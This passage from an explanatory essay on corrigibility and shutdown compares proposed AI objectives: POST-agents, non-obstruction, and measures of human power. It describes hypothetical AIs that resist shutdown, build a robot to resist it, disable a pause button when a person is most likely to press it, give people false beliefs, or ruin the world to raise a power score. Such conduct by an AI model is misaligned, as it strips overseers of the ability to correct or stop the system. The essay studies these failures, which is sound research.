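Σₗ uₗ(Xₗ),

where uₗ(Xₗ) is the expected utility of X given that shutdown comes after l steps. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given X. Thornley's examples, with equal scales for both lengths, give these results:

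| Action | Short life | Long life | POST-agent's score | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Take $1 now | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Invest for $3 later | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.97 |
| Work honestly | 1 | 101 | 102 | 100 |
| Steal | 2 | 102 | 104 | 3 |

The POST-agent allows shutdown because resisting would leave it worse off whether its life is short or long, and it gives no weight to the greater chance of a long life that resisting brings. It also invests, because a large gain in the long life can outweigh a small loss in the short one. Unlike the subagents' vetoes, the POST-agent's rule doesn't require every action to be acceptable in each scenario separately.

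The last two rows show the drawback. Stealing earns $1 more at either length, so the agent steals, although this makes an early shutdown almost certain and loses the agent a likely $100. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. Retraining works for mistakes that people can survive and correct, but not if the first reckless act does irreversible harm.

The rule conditions on the length of the agent's life, so the agent can also manipulate it in the way that do() prevented in the dispute over the button. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a long life will be profitable. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the toss goes well. Long lives are then more profitable on average, because more of them follow a good toss. In Thornley's example, the robot raises the score for a long life from 2.5 to about 3.3 and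 leaves the score for a short life unchanged, so the agent builds it. Thornley expects this to be rare, since building the robot uses resources and the agent must commit itself before the toss. After the toss, the agent would no longer benefit from resisting.

An agent can also block its button by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

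POST-agents can have accurate beliefs about shutdown, which Thornley counts as an advantage over designs that need a false belief. But their choices still ignore those beliefs, so they can make the same bad bets. With equal scales, a POST-agent would pay up to 50 cents for a coupon that pays $1 if it has a long life, even if it knew the chance of a long life was only 1 per cent. Designers can choose scales that match the probabilities they expect, but the scales don't change when somebody reaches for the button.

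To train such agents, Thornley proposes giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, while preventing them from remembering their earlier choices. They can then do well only by choosing lengths at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues tested this method in simple grid worlds, where agents collected coins and could extend the game by stepping on a button. The agents divided their choices almost evenly between the possible lengths and collected nearly as many coins as they could have in the time available. A capable agent in the real world would face a different choice, between actions that change the probability of shutdown. Thornley's argument that it would allow shutdown also assumes that resisting has some downside for the agent.

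## Human power across the goals people might have had

A shutdown button lets people give an AI one instruction. People may also want to redirect it, or use it for something its designers never thought of. Several researchers have therefore proposed judging an AI by how well people could achieve many different goals while it is running. Each scenario supposes people have a different goal, regardless of what they actually want, and the AI's score depends on how much progress they would make toward it.

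### Averaging over possible goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that an AI might be corrigible if it aimed to increase human power, given the right definition of power. A simple definition fails because spending resources on one thing leaves fewer for everything else, so an AI that maximised people's power might never let them use it. Ngo's definition asks how well people would do if they had a different goal. With a probability distribution G over goals, the AI chooses the policy π that maximises

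Σ G(g) · E[ U_g | do(goal = g), π ], summed over g,

where U_g measures how fully people achieve goal g.

Suppose a village has enough timber for one project. An AI looks after the timber and carries out requests correctly 90 per cent of the time.

| The AI's policy | Villagers want a bridge | They want a school | They want a barn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock up the timber | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
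| Build what they ask for | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Build a bridge without asking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

An AI that maximises the chance of giving the villagers what they want will build a bridge without asking if it is 95 per cent sure they want one, because 0.95 is more than 0.9. Ngo's AI instead waits for the request. Evidence about the villagers' actual goal doesn't change G, so the AI never stops preparing for the other goals. The fixed weight on a button press worked in a similar way.

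It is hard to specify what a world in which people had different goals would be like. If people valued paperclips instead of love, anyone who knew a little about evolution would realise that something was odd, and the AI might act on that. If an intervention sets the goal, the AI's best policy may be to wait until people's goals change for no apparent reason and then pursue the new ones. Ngo raised this objection himself and gave a partial answer, that thinking of someone as an agent already involves imagining them pursuing other goals.

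Commenters also objected that a superintelligent AI could change people's minds so that they valued only power. They added that it could give people a control panel for the universe that they weren't clever enough to operate, so that almost any button they pressed would make more paperclips. Ngo agreed that many concepts become fragile when the AI is superintelligent. He was less worried about the control panel, because any sensible model of people has to include the limits of their intelligence.

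### No goal worse off

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, proposed a stricter condition called non-obstruction. Let V_g(on) be the payoff people could expect with the AI switched on if they had goal g and acted on it, and let V_g(off) be the same with the AI off. The AI is non-obstructive for a set S of goals if

V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off) for every g in S.

This is a worst-case condition because it is equivalent to requiring the smallest value of V_g(on) − V_g(off) over S to be at least zero. The average difference is then also at least zero under any distribution over S.

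In Turner's example, people can choose doughnuts or dogs if they leave the AI off. If they turn it on, the AI chooses, and it can also pick pancakes. An AI that always picks pancakes obstructs everyone who prefers doughnuts or dogs, and one that always picks dogs obstructs everyone who prefers doughnuts. But an AI that asked people to choose among all three would obstruct none of these goals.

Two opposed utility functions were enough to paralyse the low-impact AI because it had to satisfy both with a single outcome. Non-obstruction is less prone to paralysis because people act on their goals. Someone who wanted a wall painted blue would ask for something different from someone who wanted it kept white, so an AI that follows requests could help whichever of them existed. However, Turner's analysis covers only one person. If both people exist and share the wall, the AI can't help one without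 obstructing the other.

### How one strange goal can forbid a useful action

Every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever turns on an AI, so no AI passes the test if S includes that goal. A less contrived goal can also rule out a useful action. Suppose an AI could build a flood barrier that would raise people's expected payoff by 0.3 under each of 999 goals and lower it by 0.1 under one, the goal of keeping the riverbank exactly as it is. The average gain is almost 0.3, but the condition forbids the barrier because of that one goal.

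Turner addresses this by choosing S, the set of goals, carefully. He leaves out silly goals and allows a small loss to avoid trivial counterexamples. He would also accept an AI that obstructs clearly immoral goals such as torture. He points out that any irreversible action makes some goal unachievable but need not affect most meaningful ones.

Designers can leave out of S the goal that nobody ever turns on an AI, since nobody loses much if they ignore it. The riverbank case is harder, because some people do want to preserve riverbanks. If S leaves out their goal, the condition doesn't protect them, and if S includes it, nobody gets a barrier. Allowing a loss of 0.1 would permit the barrier, but also a loss of 0.1 under every other goal. Asking people first helps, because someone who wanted to keep the riverbank would refuse the barrier, but people can only refuse effects they know about.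 Choosing which goals belong in S also requires designers to do part of the work of specifying human values, which the condition was meant to make less necessary.

Using a baseline in which the AI is switched off also causes problems. If another AI would soon kill everyone in that baseline, an AI that killed everyone would obstruct nothing. Turner accepts such results because his definition concerns an AI's actual effects rather than its intentions. He offers it as a way to think about designs, since nobody can work out what people would do under every possible goal. The definition is also useful for explaining manipulation. If someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever she originally preferred, the AI has obstructed most of the preferences she might have had.

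### The queen and her servants

A person can get what she wants without having any power over it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, tried to capture this in a measure of power for an AI that aims only at corrigibility. The measure compares the results of a person's own choice with the results of a choice that other values would have led her to make, and judges both by her own values v:

local power = E[ v(outcome) | action chosen by v ] − E[ v(outcome) | action chosen by v′ ].

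The other values, v′, come from a fixed distribution. In both terms, anything that responds to the person's values directly, rather than through her actions, responds to v′.

Harms's example is Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. Her local power depends on her servants:

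| Servants | Her own orders | Orders from other values | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70.0 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her orders and read her favourite from her body language | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

With the unreliable servants, she gets pizza 64.5 per cent of the time and each of the other foods 17.75 per cent, which gives 44.5. Other values are equally likely to favour any of the three foods, so orders based on them are worth the plain average, 13.3. In the last row the queen actually eats pizza every night, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference.

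The distribution of values people might have had must be fixed in advance. If it depended on people's actual values, an AI could raise their measured power by making those values more random. Harms gives simpler values more weight, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

To discourage brainwashing, Harms multiplies the AI's effect on power by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the closer people's values are to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. This also discourages the AI from telling people about the history of philosophy, since that might change their values. When people give instructions over a long period, the fixed distribution might also lead the AI to refuse to shut down, because people could later have any goal and would want a working AI to help with it. No evidence about what they will want can change this. Harms suggests giving most of the weight to the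 present.

### How the average came to reward ruin

Harms later found that an AI could score highly on this measure by ruining the world. To see how, suppose that people's actions reveal their values exactly, that the AI can also detect their values in other ways, and that it is powerful enough to bring about any outcome. Let f(x, y) be the outcome it chooses when it detects values x and people's actions reveal values y. The measure becomes

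E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ].

The detected and revealed values usually differ in the first term but always match in the second, which is subtracted. The AI can therefore obey people when the values differ and make the world as bad as possible when they match. The values also occasionally match in the first term, when v and v′ happen to be the same, but this doesn't lower the objective because the two terms then cancel.

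Suppose there are ten equally likely goals. Under each goal, that goal's best outcome is worth 100, the other goals' best outcomes are worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −100.

| The AI's policy | Average of first term | Average of second term | Measured power | What people actually get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Obey if the values differ, ruin the world if they match | 80 | −100 | 180 | −100 |

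In reality people's actions reflect their values, so the AI would always see a match and ruin the world. It could make the second term very bad without knowing which values v would be used to judge the outcome, because some outcomes are terrible by almost any values. Harms had reasoned that not knowing v would prevent the AI from doing this.

This objective is an average and contains no minimum, yet it produces behaviour as extreme as any worst-case rule in the earlier examples because it uses a baseline that the AI can lower. *Harms* also subtracts the power people would have if the AI did nothing, but this causes no problem because the AI's choice of policy doesn't affect that power.

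### Attempts to repair the measure

The obvious repair is to drop the subtracted term and maximise only the first. Harms also considered keeping the subtraction but letting the AI detect a third, unrelated set of values in the second term, so that a match would no longer show which term applied. A reader suggested halving the subtracted term. In the ten-goal example, the scores are:

| Measure | Always obey | Ruin the world on a match |
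|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 180 |
| No subtraction | 100 | 80 |
| Third set of values | 90 | 81 |
| Half the subtraction | 95 | 130 |

In this example, halving the term doesn't stop the AI from ruining the world. It would do so only if there were fewer than three possible goals, because a match would then be common enough in the first term for ruin to lower the objective's overall value. The reader believed that halving the term would prevent ruin, though it wouldn't stop the AI from accumulating resources for its user.

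A third set of values removes the reward for ruining everything, but still rewards outcomes for being bad under goals the person doesn't have. The AI maximises the difference between an outcome's value to the person who asked for it and its average value across all the goals. An outcome worth 100 to her and −100 under each of the other nine goals would score 180, twice as much as ordinary obedience. Harms didn't recommend this version, which he thought complicated and unconvincing as a definition of power.

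Without any subtraction, the measure is close to Ngo's average. Its weakness is that when people's instructions are vague, the AI acts on whichever goals have the most weight in the fixed distribution. If most of those goals would benefit from a more powerful AI, it may gather power until people make themselves clear. Harms concluded that his formulas were best discarded, except as a warning. He had already said he would rather train an AI on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour than on an equation.

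### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power without subtracting anything. A goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want to reach. C(g) is the probability that she would reach goal g if she had it, given how people and the AI behave. Her power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over her possible goals.

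Someone who can reach any of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power. C(g) always lies between 0 and 1, so a goal can't dominate just because it was recorded on a larger scale, which could happen with the farm AI's utility functions.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliability. With ζ = 2, two certain goals are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each are worth 0 bits. This makes the measure almost the opposite of a worst-case rule across goals. If a person could reach each of two goals with probability 0.5, an AI could raise her power by changing the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, although the minimum would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. A strange goal that nobody can reach contributes zero, so it doesn't restrict what the AI can do. But the AI may also neglect a difficult goal that is the one she actually has.

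The designers still have to decide what counts as one goal. Suppose a town's residents can already reach eight goals with certainty, and an AI can open either a hospital or an ice-cream shop. If being cured counts as one goal and each of 24 flavours counts separately, the hospital raises their power from 3 to about 3.2 bits and the shop raises it to 5. If the designers instead count curing each of 30 illnesses as a separate goal, the hospital raises it to about 5.2 bits, more than the shop does. This is a serious problem for Ngo's hope that the exact distribution of goals wouldn't matter much.

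In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to list the goals separately. The result then depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states.

### Between the average and the least powerful person

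Across people, the measure leans towards the worst case. If person h has power Iₕ, the group's power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·Iₕ), summed over people.

This has nearly the same form as the soft minimum, and the least powerful person counts for more as ξ increases. Suppose an AI can give two people 3 bits of power each, or give one of them 2 bits and the other 10. The second option gives them twice as much power on average, but the AI prefers the first if ξ is 1 or more.

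In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. At that setting, no gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for taking that choice away. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham generalise the result. If the others also have 1 bit each, no gain to k of them can make up for the loss as long as

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 1, the guarantee protects one person's last choice against gains to only one other person. If two others each went from 1 bit to more than 2 bits, the AI would accept the loss of that choice. ξ would have to be about 33 to protect it against gains to everyone else in a population of eight billion.

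Two more parameters do the same job for time and chance. The AI tries to minimise the expected value of

[ Σₜ γᵗ · 2^(−η·Pₜ) ]^ρ,

where Pₜ is the group's power t steps from now and γ is a discount factor. A larger η makes the AI more reluctant to let power fall at one time in exchange for gains at another, and a larger ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms, but leave the values of ξ, η and ρ as moral choices for the designers.

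These choices determine whether a very unlikely scenario controls the AI's behaviour. Consider one person at one moment, so that only the product ξηρ matters. She has 10 bits of power, and the AI could raise this to 11 with a one in ten thousand risk of leaving her with none. If the product is 1, the expected penalty falls from about 0.00098 to 0.00059, so the AI takes the risk. If the product is 2, the expected penalty rises from about one in a million to one in ten thousand, so the AI refuses. At a ξ of 33, with η and ρ equal to 1, it would refuse even a one in a trillion trillion risk. Designers can avoid this by making η or ρ very small, which the 2026 version permits, but the AI would then give less weight to power being uneven over time or uncertain.

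Neither version always takes the action with the best score. The 2025 policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to its cost raised to the power −β. With β = 5, an action with half the cost of another is 32 times as likely to be chosen, so an AI choosing between the two picks the worse one about 3 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham want this randomness because the measure surely leaves out some aspects of power, and an AI that always maximised it might sacrifice them. The randomness is less attractive when the worse action is irreversible.

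### What such an AI would do

Ngo's commenter worried about a control panel that nobody could operate. An AI using this measure wouldn't offer one, because C(g) takes people's mistakes into account. If a person's skill at choosing is β_h, the best number of options for her is roughly

(exp(β_h) − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With ζ = 2, the person's power is greatest with about 6 options at a skill of 2 and about 19 at a skill of 3. With more options than that, she picks the wrong one so often that her power falls.

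The AI would also ask people to confirm their orders. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time and loses 1 per cent of a goal's value for each step of delay. Each goal scores 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the AI asks once.

The 2025 design takes a true minimum in one place. When the AI predicts what people will do, it assumes they expect it to take the worst action it hasn't publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption, which they don't claim is realistic, because it gives the AI a reason to make binding promises and label its buttons correctly, since people who know what the AI will do can plan around it.

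The results for shutdown are less reassuring. The AI counts its own help as part of people's power, so it would usually disable a button that destroyed it. In one calculation by Heitzig and Potham, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven, so it would disable the button when she was most likely to use it. The AI might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such behaviour is undesirable, because it happens only when it increases measured power. This defence is weak because they also expect the measure to miss important aspects of power.

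The experimental evidence is slight. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that averaging over goals can produce helpful behaviour without guessing what the person wants. The grid held only one person, so the experiment couldn't test the protection for the least powerful. The 2026 paper adds theory but no experiments.

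### People the AI isn't trying to help

Other experiments show why the rule for combining different people's power matters. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes assistants trained to increase one user's power while a bystander pursued her own goals in the same grid. Its measure of power is how much a person's actions help predict where things end up, an older measure that doesn't refer to goals. An assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if her power is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

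This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. Assistants could move boxes, and moving one out of the user's way could block the bystander. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same layout, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves fewer for the rest of the team.

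Heitzig and Potham's formula would count the bystander, but nobody has reported testing it in these grids. Even a formula that includes everyone can allow harm to a bystander, because at ξ = 1 large enough gains to several other people can outweigh that harm.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using their measure as a constraint, so that an AI could help its user in any way that didn't reduce everyone's long-term power. This would be more permissive than non-obstruction, since gains on some goals could offset a loss on another. Another suggestion is to replace the equal weights on goals with weights that the AI updates as it learns what people want. That would make the AI more useful to people whose goals it had learned, but it would also weaken its reason to keep listening. If the village AI updated its weights until the bridge had 95 per cent of the weight, it would again build the bridge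 without asking.
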